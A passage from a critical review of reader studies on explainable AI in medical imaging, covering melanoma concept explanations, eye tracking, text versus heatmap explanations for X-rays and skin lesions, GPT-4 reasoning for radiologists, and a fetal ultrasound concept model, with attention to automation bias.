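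The words "strong" and "some", which were meant to alert clinicians to uncertain predictions, had no measurable effect on their trust. Trust averaged 6.95 when the system reported strong evidence of at least one characteristic and 6.96 when it did not. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses differed slightly (7.82 and 7.69, respectively). ExAID uses similar wording to convey uncertainty, so it may have the same problem. A clinician may read "some evidence" as one more reason for the diagnosis.

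The researchers also compared the characteristics in each explanation with those the same clinician had chosen in phase 1. For lesions that both the clinician and the system called melanoma, more overlap went with more trust, though the correlation was weak (0.23). For nevi, it was slightly negative (−0.1), which the researchers suspect is due to the labels. One annotator had explained most nevi with the term "melanoma simulator", a mole that looks like a melanoma, and this became the system's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus. Many clinicians did not accept this reason, and it names no visible feature that a dermatologist could look for in the photograph.

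The overlap between the system's reasons and a clinician's was generally low, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was close to the overlap between two clinicians looking at the same lesion, which was 0.28. A dermatologist using such a system will therefore often see reasons they would not have chosen.

### Tracking dermatologists' eyes

An explanation can also fail because readers don't look at it. The 2024 paper cites an earlier large reader study in dermoscopy, by Tschandl and colleagues, whose participants mostly ignored the explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, therefore recorded dermatologists' eye movements during diagnosis. Each dermatologist diagnosed the same eight melanomas and eight nevi twice, again at least two weeks apart, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with text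 and outlined regions added. Most took part at home with a webcam, and 25 wore a more precise dedicated eye tracker.

A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one point. More fixations on a lesion may mean that the dermatologist is uncertain or finds the case difficult.

| Measure | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all 76 dermatologists | 79.9% (77.0–82.6) | 82.7% (80.3–85.0) |
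| Balanced accuracy, webcam group (51) | 77.8% (74.3–81.3) | 81.0% (77.8–84.0) |
| Balanced accuracy, eye tracker group (25) | 84.0% (80.0–88.0) | 86.3% (83.5–88.5) |
| Fixations per lesion when the dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 (13.5–14.9) | 16.7 (15.9–17.5) |
| Fixations per lesion when the dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 (17.8–21.4) | 22.7 (20.2–25.1) |

This time accuracy rose significantly, by 2.8 percentage points (P = 0.013), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.0. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, so the gain amounts to one additional correct diagnosis for about every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The gain was similar in the smaller eye tracker group but not significant.

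Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a gain when the 2024 study had not. The dermatologists only had to diagnose, without also rating their confidence and trust. The classifier was better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its internal test set. The screen showed only the explanation the system was most confident about, whereas the earlier version had also shown less certain ones. That would fit with interviews in which clinicians said they wanted short explanations. But the team made all these changes at once, so the study can't show which mattered. The results may not differ, because the 0.9 points from 2024 fall within the new study's interval.

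Some of the gain may have come from the dermatologists following the AI more often. In the cases with eye-tracking data, they agreed with it 644 times out of 753 without explanations and 658 times with them. When a classifier is right more often than its users, agreeing with it more often raises their accuracy, whether or not they understand its reasons.

### What the fixations can and cannot show

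Explanations increased the number of fixations by two to three per lesion, unsurprisingly, since there was more on the screen to look at. The dermatologists evidently looked at some of the additional material, but the main results do not separate fixations on the text from fixations on the photograph. Chanda and colleagues also acknowledge that eye tracking cannot show why somebody looked at a point. A dermatologist who returns to the same spot several times may be checking a claim about it, or may not understand the claim.

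The clearest finding is that dermatologists looked harder at a lesion when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, with or without an explanation. A good second opinion should prompt a closer look. But the disagreement may not have been the cause, since difficult lesions could lead dermatologists both to disagree with the AI and to look harder.

A press release from DKFZ (2025), the German Cancer Research Center, went further, quoting the senior author as saying that explainable AI increases diagnostic confidence, supports endurance in difficult cases and can help prevent fatigue. The study did not collect confidence ratings or measure fatigue. The claim about endurance may rest on a result for difficult lesions, defined as those on which the dermatologists disagreed most. Without explanations, these lesions drew slightly more fixations (correlation 0.14). With explanations, the correlation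 was 0.01 when the webcam and eye-tracker groups were pooled, but 0.13 in each group separately. The eye tracker recorded about twice as many fixations as the webcams, so pooling the groups could easily have hidden the relationship.

The two studies' results also differ on who benefits. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from the explanations (correlation 0.2, 95% CI 0.02–0.37), and those who rarely used dermoscopy became less accurate. The researchers inferred that explanations help people who already know the vocabulary. The eye-tracking study found no such relationship (correlation −0.08), but it measured experience by years as a dermatologist rather than by how often someone used a dermatoscope, and a doctor can practise for 20 years and rarely use one.

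### Explanations always came last

In both studies, every participant worked with the plain AI diagnosis before seeing the explanations, so any improvement from practice would look like a benefit of the explanations. If, for example, diagnosing the same lesions a second time with the plain AI would have raised accuracy by 2 points, the explanations contributed only 0.8 of the 2.8 points gained in the eye-tracking study. The fixed order could also have hidden a real benefit, because some clinicians may have been bored and less careful by the third round of the 2024 study.

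Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The research they cite is about radiology, but they expect the same to hold for skin lesions. The participants also had a break of about three weeks on average, which makes it less likely that they remembered individual answers. Practice could still have improved their performance, because a dermatologist may have become used to the website, to judging moles without seeing the patient, or to the AI's typical mistakes.

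In phase 1 of the 2024 study, almost all the clinicians spent up to half an hour choosing characteristics from the system's own list and drawing them on the images. They therefore already knew the vocabulary when they saw explanations in phase 3. A dermatologist who starts using such a system in a clinic would not have had this training, so the explanations might work less well there.

A crossover design would solve most of this. Half the dermatologists would see the explanations first and half would see them second, so practice would affect both conditions equally. Alternatively, a control group could use the plain AI twice, and its improvement would show the size of the practice effect. Either option would have been possible with the same number of participants.

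Half of the lesions were melanomas, whereas most moles that a dermatologist sees are clearly benign. Changing the order would not remove this difference. An explanation that makes doctors slightly more willing to diagnose melanoma could look helpful in such a study but lead to many unnecessary operations in practice.

### Text and regions together

The explanations combined text with outlined regions, and the text also described how strong the evidence was. Any of these could have caused the changes in trust, confidence or accuracy. The outlines came from Grad-CAM, a saliency method, so the studies aren't evidence that text works better than heatmaps.

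A reviewer of the 2024 paper asked why the team had combined text and images. According to the published *Peer Review File*, the consulting dermatologists wanted both, and so did most respondents in a survey by the same research group. The researchers also argued that marking a region without describing it in words makes the dermatologist guess what the system found there. But they said the separate effects of text and images were an open question that they planned to study.

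To separate the effects of text and outlines, a study would need four conditions: the diagnosis alone, with text, with outlines, and with both. The combination might matter more than either part. Clinicians can check a sentence such as "strong evidence of grey patterns" more easily when an outline shows them where to look, and they can interpret the outline more easily when they know which feature to look for. Results for the combination are relevant to ExAID, which can show a map for each concept beside its text, but less relevant to systems that produce only a written report.

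### How far the results apply to ExAID

The explanation in the 2024 study is built into the classifier, as in a concept bottleneck model, so the text lists the characteristics that produced the diagnosis. ExAID's post-hoc sentences are not guaranteed to do this, so dermatologists who trusted them more might be trusting reasons the classifier did not use.

The explanations also differ in content. Under the rule of two characteristics, the explanation for a melanoma diagnosis always includes evidence for it, whereas ExAID can diagnose a nevus "despite strong evidence of streaks". Neither study tested how dermatologists react to a sentence that gives evidence against the diagnosis. Such sentences might lower trust, which would be an advantage when the diagnosis is wrong.

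A built-in explanation can still be wrong, for example if the system mistakes a ruler for a melanoma characteristic. The researchers tested this by pasting two kinds of ruler into the test images. The system's outputs changed less than an ordinary classifier's, by 0.001 rather than 0.006 for one ruler and by 0.018 rather than 0.032 for the other. This comparison somewhat favors the system because the researchers averaged its outputs over all characteristics, so small changes in the rest would have diluted a large change in one.

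The eye-tracking study used a different version of the system. To improve its accuracy on new images, Chanda and colleagues added a separate output for the diagnosis and trained it on images with and without annotated characteristics. The diagnosis and the characteristics are both computed from the same internal activity, but the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the characteristics. This makes the newer system more like ExAID, although its concepts were still part of the training. The only significant gain in clinicians' accuracy therefore comes from explanations that may not show what the diagnosis depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment illustrated that users can make better decisions with an explanation that isn't faithful.

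### Prostate scans

For other kinds of images, the most useful overview is a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* It covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, of which 37 used heatmaps or similar methods and only six used concepts. The median number of clinicians per study was 10, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

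In three of the studies, radiologists read prostate MRI scans. Gulum and colleagues tested post-hoc heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, with 10 radiologists in 2022 and again with 10 in 2024. The heatmaps did not help them detect lesions more accurately. In the later study, the radiologists found the heatmaps hard to understand, did not trust them and saw no clinical use for them, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places.

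*Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that justifies its predictions with features from PI-RADS, the standard scheme radiologists use to rate how suspicious a prostate lesion is. According to Ud Din and colleagues, seven radiologists tested it, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their PI-RADS scores. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging quoted the team as saying that such feedback may also help identify "obvious misclassifications".

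Ud Din and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. That is plausible, but the three studies did not compare the explanations directly. They tested different AI systems on different tasks, and Hamm's system was interactive. A heatmap that marks the wrong place may also reflect a poor model rather than a poor explanation method. In an earlier conference report, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that the system that did well also laid a coloured map of its predictions over the scan. The radiologists therefore had both concepts and locations, as in the melanoma studies.

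The choice of outcome may also have favoured the concept-based system. An explanation that lists PI-RADS features gives a radiologist much of what a PI-RADS score requires, so it could improve scoring without improving decisions about which patients need a biopsy. The study also had only seven participants, and a few enthusiastic radiologists could have determined the result. The review's rules rate any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

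### Lung nodules and misplaced confidence

Explanations that use familiar concepts can make a model's mistakes more convincing. In a 2024 study by Gallée and colleagues, six clinicians assessed a classifier for lung nodules, which are small round spots in the lung that may be cancerous. The classifier explained its predictions with scores for the nodule's attributes and with prototypes, which are typical examples it had learned to compare new images with. According to a review by Ud Din and colleagues, these explanations increased the clinicians' confidence in both correct and wrong predictions. The review also cites the study for a form of automation bias, in which the explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong.

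Even an accurate attribute score can make a clinician more confident in a wrong diagnosis. If a classifier wrongly labels a nodule malignant but correctly reports an irregular edge, the clinician checks the edge, sees that it is irregular and feels reassured. The clinician may treat this as confirmation of the diagnosis, even though some benign nodules also have irregular edges.

This finding does not fit well with the review's conclusion that concept-based and example-based explanations support good judgement without making doctors complacent. Ud Din and colleagues discuss the finding in their section on heatmaps, although the explanations were concept scores and examples. They cite neither of the two melanoma studies, perhaps because their search required terms such as "survey" or "questionnaire". Including the 2024 melanoma study would have added 116 clinicians to a small group of concept-based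 studies, and evidence of a possible increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses.

Six clinicians are too few to estimate how often explanations mislead doctors, and the melanoma study had too few wrong predictions per clinician. A study of this risk could deliberately include more wrong predictions, such as eight among 24 images. It would also need some wrong predictions explained by convincing concepts and some explained by concepts visibly absent from the image, because a dermatologist has a fair chance of catching only the second kind by checking the text against the image.

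## Experiments comparing written explanations with heatmaps

The melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues showed dermatologists text and outlined regions together, so they can't separate their effects. Other researchers have varied the form of explanation while keeping the AI's predictions the same or similar. In the experiments that included text, a language model wrote it, and none used sentences built from a classifier's concept scores. These experiments are still the best evidence on how people react to a diagnosis explained in words, and they also show when such explanations cause automation bias.

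### One chest X-ray classifier, four conditions

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct comparison. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, but the researchers did not aim to recruit specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, with a heatmap, with text, and with both. The advice was a single finding, such as "pneumonia", which participants judged to be not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the images so that the advice was right 70% of the time. They randomised the order of the conditions for each participant, which avoids the main weakness of the melanoma studies. Participants believed they were working with four different AI models, but the same classifier supplied all the advice.

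The heatmaps were Grad-CAM maps. A language model wrote the text explanations from the output of the classifier's image-processing layers and the predicted finding, so it had more access to the classifier than a language model given only the image and the label. But it had no concept scores. It was trained on explanations in radiologists' reports, which rewarded text that resembled those explanations rather than text that reported what had produced the prediction.

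Over all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were right 6.2 percentage points less often with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less often than with both. Each participant saw about six wrong pieces of advice per condition, so replacing the heatmap with text led to about one extra error for every three participants. Text made people agree with the AI more often in general (67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions). Agreement helps when the advice is right, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

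The participants liked text best, giving it an average rank of 1.85 out of 4. Heatmaps came last at 3.11, slightly behind no explanation (2.98). Participants estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were identical. They spent 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text, compared with 39.6 with heatmaps and 36.0 with the advice alone.

These opinions of heatmaps are less favorable than those in much of the literature. Ud Din and colleagues found in their review that heatmaps were often associated with better impressions of a system, but that their effect on decisions was less clear. Clinicians may rate a heatmap well when the alternative is no explanation, but poorly once they have seen the same advice explained in words.

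### Accurate reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. This is separate from the correctness of the advice. A text might correctly describe a cloudy area at the base of the left lung but attribute it to pneumonia when the cause is something else. It is also separate from faithfulness, which the experiment did not measure. Splitting the explanations into a better-rated and a worse-rated half gives four situations:

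| | AI's advice is wrong | AI's advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Worse explanation | "Revealing": the reader may notice the error | "Confusing": the reader may doubt good advice |
| Better explanation | "Misleading": the reader may accept bad advice | "Convincing": the reader has good reason to agree |

The most dangerous case is wrong advice with a well-rated text explanation. Participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with such advice than with wrong advice that had no explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, and well-rated explanations led participants to agree.

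When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants with text explanations were right 6.6 percentage points more often than those with heatmaps. They seem to have overlooked the mistakes in the text and accepted the advice anyway. Overlooking such mistakes makes them less accurate when the advice is wrong.

Text and heatmap together did best in the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matches that of the advice. Accuracy there was 7.1 points higher with both than with text alone, and 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone. In the other two cases, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance, and heatmaps alone lowered it by 4.9 points. Kayser and colleagues conclude that the combination is the most useful form. But a doctor can't know in advance which of the four cases applies, and over all cases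 the combination was not significantly better than the advice alone. Although the study was preregistered, it tested many subsets, so any single difference could be due to chance.

This result could still help developers. An explanation helps most if it is visibly bad whenever the diagnosis is wrong, so a system trained to justify any label well will produce too many convincing explanations for wrong diagnoses.

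### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments using skin photographs, one with lay people and one with doctors. A later version appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or nevi. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of help: the prediction with a confidence value, a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text.

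GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the text. It received the photograph and the classifier's label but none of the classifier's internal activity, so its texts were free-text rationales in the strict sense. The prompt told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis in short bullet points and say nothing else, which did not allow it to say that a label was wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made the texts sound more confident.

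The preprint gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of help:

| Help | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| GPT-4V text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. The order of the rows is the same in every column, which suggests that the explanations mostly differed in how strongly they moved people towards the AI's answer. If $g$ is the gain when the AI is right, $\ell$ the loss when it is wrong and $p$ the share of correct predictions, the average change in accuracy is

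$$\Delta = p\,g - (1-p)\,\ell.$$

For text with 10 correct predictions out of 12, this gives $0.833 \times 13.4 - 0.167 \times 21.1 = 7.6$ points, which matches the table apart from rounding. The change is zero when the AI is right a fraction $p = \ell/(g+\ell)$ of the time, which is 61% for text and 62% for Grad-CAM. If people kept reacting the same way, an AI that was right half the time would lower their accuracy by 3.9 points with text and 2.9 with a heatmap, while one that was right 95% of the time would raise it by 11.7 and 8.3 points. Text was thus no worse than a heatmap at helping people tell good advice from bad, but it made both good and bad advice affect their accuracy more.

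The evidence that text and heatmaps differ is weaker than the table suggests. Text produced a larger gain and a larger loss than Grad-CAM, but neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.31 and P = 0.16, respectively). Compared with the prediction alone, however, text significantly widened the gap between results with right and wrong advice (P = 0.035).

Lay people were also poor judges of the texts. When the AI was right but three dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, text still raised accuracy by about 11 points more than a heatmap did. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the published version, Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

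The misleading texts rarely described features that were absent from the photograph. In one case, the classifier had labelled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the written explanation was that its two halves did not match. Checking this text against the photograph would have revealed little wrong with it. But many harmless moles are slightly asymmetrical, and a lay person cannot tell how much asymmetry is suspicious.

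The improvement in average accuracy came mostly from fewer false alarms. With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 11.1 points for nevi but by only 0.5 points for melanomas, and the melanoma increase was not significant.

### The same explanations for primary care physicians

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases, such as eczema and Lyme disease, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. According to Zewe, the published version reports that these physicians did best with the AI's prediction alone and that text explanations improved their accuracy least. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a statement from the lead author's department at Columbia University, adds that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when its wrong advice came with a convincing explanation.

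This looks like the opposite of the lay result, but the preprint gives reasons for caution about both findings. The bare prediction raised the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis by 25.8 points and text raised it by 17.7, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant (95% CI from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better for text). The physicians were split into eight groups, so only about 19 saw each combination of explanation and order, and the ranking of the explanations could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

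Accuracy may have held steady under wrong advice because of a floor effect. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who would have been wrong anyway loses no accuracy by adopting the AI's wrong answer, so most of them could have followed all the bad advice without a large fall in accuracy. Testing whether they resisted it would require counting how often they switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

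Xu and colleagues tried to rule out that the task's difficulty explained the result by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. They classed participants as "deferential" if they diagnosed at least some images correctly when the AI was right and none when it was wrong. This measure has a similar problem, because a participant who ignored the AI on the images it got wrong, but also misdiagnosed them, counts as deferential. The comparison still supports some effect of experience, since both groups did the same task.

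Text had one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely with text (correlation 0.49) than without AI (0.08). They were more often sure when they were right and unsure when they were wrong. For lay people, text made confidence match accuracy less closely when the AI was wrong.

The experiment also made the classifier seem more accurate than it was. Its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was 47.8%, but the researchers selected images so that it was right in about 79% of cases. A clinic using the same classifier on ordinary patients would see many more fluent explanations of wrong diagnoses.

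### Radiologists and longer arguments

The format of a text explanation might affect whether it misleads. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The standard output named one diagnosis, with at most a brief rationale. The differential diagnosis listed five possible diseases with a short comment on each. The third gave step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Each radiologist worked through 20 published cases, each with a short patient history and one or two CT or MRI images.

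The experiment had no heatmap condition. GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis, not a separate classifier's, and it did not use concept scores. It also had the written history, which in the paper's example already listed a mass behind the eye and several masses in the liver. Much of the explanation therefore interpreted findings that the radiologist had just read, rather than describing what a network had detected in a photograph.

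Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 points more often than those without AI (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points ahead of the standard output and 9.7 points ahead of the list of five. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures on how often radiologists adopted its diagnosis support this only in part:

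| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists adopted a correct diagnosis | Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first entry, 80% for the list | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The adoption figures are for cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were both correct or both wrong. Radiologists were much better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis when it came with reasoning than when it appeared at the top of a list. But they did no better than radiologists given the standard output, which had a third as many words.

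Part of the advantage over the standard output arose because GPT-4 diagnosed more cases correctly when the prompt asked for reasoning. If nine in ten radiologists adopted it, one more correct GPT-4 diagnosis in 20 cases could raise their accuracy by up to about 4.5 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for GPT-4's correctness, but they found no significant effect when they compared only cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which AI help mattered most.

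The list of five shows that more information can also narrow a doctor's thinking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists assume the five options are complete and stop considering others. A concept-based text poses a similar risk if a dermatologist assumes its short list of concepts covers everything worth seeing in the lesion.

### What a heatmap adds to a bare prediction

Experiments without written explanations show how much a heatmap contributes on its own. In one experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 points, and the heatmap added 0.8.

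The 2022 breast imaging study *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* also found no significant gain from the heatmap alone. Three of its four radiologists still valued the heatmap for checking the algorithm. They reported changing their minds when the AI was 70% to 80% certain and the heatmap looked plausible. So a heatmap can also persuade radiologists, at least when shown with the AI's certainty.

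The largest of these experiments involved 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions on mammograms. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports that they were right 78% of the time after consulting a correct AI suggestion and wrong 72% of the time after consulting an incorrect one. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, since images that mislead an AI may also be hard for people. The error rate did not differ significantly between the experimental groups, with or without explanations. The radiologists often opened the heatmap, frequently before looking at the AI's suggestion, but mostly ignored the numerical explanations.

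More detailed explanations did not consistently raise trust or accuracy in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), in which 28 clinicians received increasing levels of explanation for breast cancer diagnoses. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian and Asan, 2025), apparently on the same experiment, reports that high confidence values increased trust but led clinicians to rely on the AI too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low values made them slower and more cautious. The experiment did not test concept-based sentences, but the finding on confidence values still matters for a text that reports "strong evidence", because a reader may treat the phrase as a confidence value.

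One experiment contradicts this. Researchers gave radiologists deliberately manipulated AI results, and heatmaps reduced automation bias among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's trade press report *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists seem to have used the AI without heatmaps first, so practice or growing suspicion may explain part of the drop. A manipulated result may also come with a heatmap that is obviously in the wrong place, which is the "revealing" case in Kayser and colleagues' scheme. An ordinary classifier mistake may look more plausible.

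Precise locations can have the opposite effect. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study in which physicians risked relying too much on an AI that pointed to a specific area of an X-ray. Kayser and colleagues' heatmaps were probably blurry, because they came from a network whose last maps have only 7 by 7 cells. If the blur made their participants sceptical, a sharper heatmap might remove that protection against relying too much on the AI.

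### Why a sentence may persuade more than a heatmap

Readers have to interpret a heatmap themselves. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, a 2022 study on lung cancer screening, radiologists named what they saw, such as a vessel or a nodule, in 41 areas that heatmaps had highlighted. They all agreed on the main label for only five areas. A written explanation containing the word "nodule" gives the reader a label, but the classifier may not have responded to a nodule.

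Xu and colleagues suggest that a text also gives the reader a complete argument from visible features to a conclusion, and that accepting it takes less effort than interpreting a heatmap. Naming a feature can then change what the reader sees, since someone who has just read "irregular border" will look for irregularities along the border and probably find some. This explanation fits the results for lay participants, but the experiment did not measure effort or record where people looked.

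Heatmaps may also protect readers from bad advice by making the AI seem less accurate. Kayser and colleagues' participants thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate, and people follow a system less if they think it is often wrong. This would explain why they accepted bad advice less often with heatmaps than with text, and rejected good advice more often when the explanation was poor. Distrust alone can't explain why the combination of text and heatmap did best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. Participants must have got some usable information from having both, plausibly because the heatmap showed them where to check the text's claim.

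The tone of the text is another possible cause. GPT-4V was instructed to list only criteria it was certain of, so its texts expressed little doubt. Kayser and colleagues' texts imitated radiologists' reports, including their hedges, and still led to over-reliance, which suggests that mild hedging may not prevent it. The 2024 melanoma study supports this, since trust hardly differed between explanations with "strong" evidence and those with only "some". An experiment could test the effect of tone directly by presenting the same findings in confident and doubtful wording.

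### How much expertise protects

The studies disagree about who is at risk. In the Columbia statement, Xu attributes the difference between lay people and physicians to how they use an explanation. Experienced doctors compare it with what they already know, whereas less experienced users treat it as part of the evidence. The medical students' results fit this idea, as do those of Kayser and colleagues, whose participants had some training but were mostly not specialists.

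The results from the radiologists, who were specialists working in their own field, fit it less well. When GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in its list of five, they still adopted it 63% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80% if the explanation was wrong too. In the mammography experiment, the error rate did not differ significantly with experience in the task. In the experiment with manipulated results, expertise reduced automation bias, but the most experienced radiologists still showed it in 30% of cases with the plain AI and in about one in six with heatmaps.

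The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Xu and colleagues measured whether accuracy fell, but accuracy that starts at 11.5% has little room to fall. Spitzer and colleagues counted how often doctors gave the AI's wrong answer, which also works for difficult cases. The primary care physicians had general experience but were not experts in this task. Anyone who attributes their resistance to expertise has to explain why they made so few correct diagnoses.

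People with the least expertise can also gain the most. In *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Morton describes an experiment in which annotated advice on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians but helped radiologists only slightly. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with laypeople, those who deferred to the AI had been less accurate without it (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). A hospital can't solve the problem by giving explanations only to experts, because that would withhold help from the doctors who need it most.

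### Showing the AI's answer first or last

Half of Xu and colleagues' participants saw the AI's advice before making a decision and half saw it afterwards. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either experiment. In the preprint, though, showing the advice first increased the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant after adjustment for other factors. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, with text. The Columbia statement also says that physicians deferred particularly strongly when text was shown first.

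Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if doctors received them early and did little once the doctors had formed a hypothesis. The two positions are compatible because early advice has more influence, which helps if the advice is right and harms if it is wrong. For a second opinion like ExAID's, the case is stronger for showing the text after the clinician has made a diagnosis.

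### What carries over to concept-based text

A concept-based sentence and a free-text rationale can look identical to a reader. If people accept a rationale because it is easy to read and names visible features, they will probably accept ExAID's sentences for the same reasons. This is a particular concern when the diagnosis is wrong, because ExAID may still name concepts that are present in the lesion, which could mislead the reader.

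The effect may not be the same size for ExAID, because its texts have different content. GPT-4V had to justify the label it received, whereas ExAID computes its concept scores separately from the label and can report streaks as evidence against "nevus". In the best case, its text looks wrong when the diagnosis is wrong, which warns the reader. None of these experiments gave participants a text that contradicted its own diagnosis, so their results may overstate the danger of ExAID's sentences. They could also understate it if dermatologists trust a familiar vocabulary more than ordinary prose. The step-by-step explanations were also longer, averaging 189 words, while an ExAID sentence has perhaps a dozen.

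In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, adding a heatmap to the text removed the disadvantage that text had when the AI's advice was wrong. ExAID shows its concept maps only on request, so a doctor in a hurry would see only the text. Showing the map for at least the strongest concept by default would be a sensible precaution. But the maps in the experiment explained the diagnosis, while ExAID's explain a concept score. A map that correctly marks the streaks could instead make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

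None of the experiments varied faithfulness, so they don't show whether faithful explanations lead to better decisions than unfaithful ones. To test this, researchers could use one classifier and one sentence template and change only the source of the concepts. One group of dermatologists would see concepts that the classifier demonstrably used, and another would see concepts that a language model chose to fit the label. A third group would see a heatmap, and a fourth only the diagnosis. If about a third of the diagnoses were wrong, the experiment could show whether seeing the classifier's own concepts helps dermatologists catch its mistakes.

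## Use in hospitals and the state of the evidence as a whole

The clinicians in the studies above diagnosed stored images, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. In a hospital, they may have to take the image themselves, work under time pressure and take responsibility for the result. Programs can fail there for reasons that a laboratory test does not reveal. Wong, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting*, cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that rejected 21% of the images in real clinics, although people could read them. Few teams have tested explanations under such conditions. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, only 17 of 387 studies in that field evaluated their explanations beyond displaying them.

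### Fetal scans in Denmark

One of the concept-based systems closest to clinical use checks fetal ultrasound scans. To estimate a fetus's weight, a clinician measures its head, abdomen and thigh bone, each in a prescribed view (a *standard plane*). In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a concept bottleneck model that assesses whether an image meets the standard. The model outlines the anatomical structures, scores properties such as symmetry and magnification, and computes its assessment from these scores. The clinician sees the outlines and scores but gets no written explanation.

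Two experts checked 120 images and agreed with the outlines in 83.3% of cases and with the concept explanations in 74.2%. Then 46 clinicians from six hospitals each looked at 12 still images and said whether the explanations were useful. Of 549 votes on the concept explanations, 412 (75%) were "useful", 64 neutral and 73 "not useful". The team calls the study prospective because it also tested the model on 100 newly recorded scans, but nobody used the explanations while scanning a patient.

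Experts voted the feedback "useful" 80.1% of the time, but trainees, who have the most to learn from it, did so only 66.7% of the time. Clinicians also tended to find the feedback less useful when the image was poor, which is when they would need it most. Bashir and colleagues point out that the people who like the feedback are not necessarily the ones who benefit from it. Their study did not test whether the model improved scans or patient outcomes.

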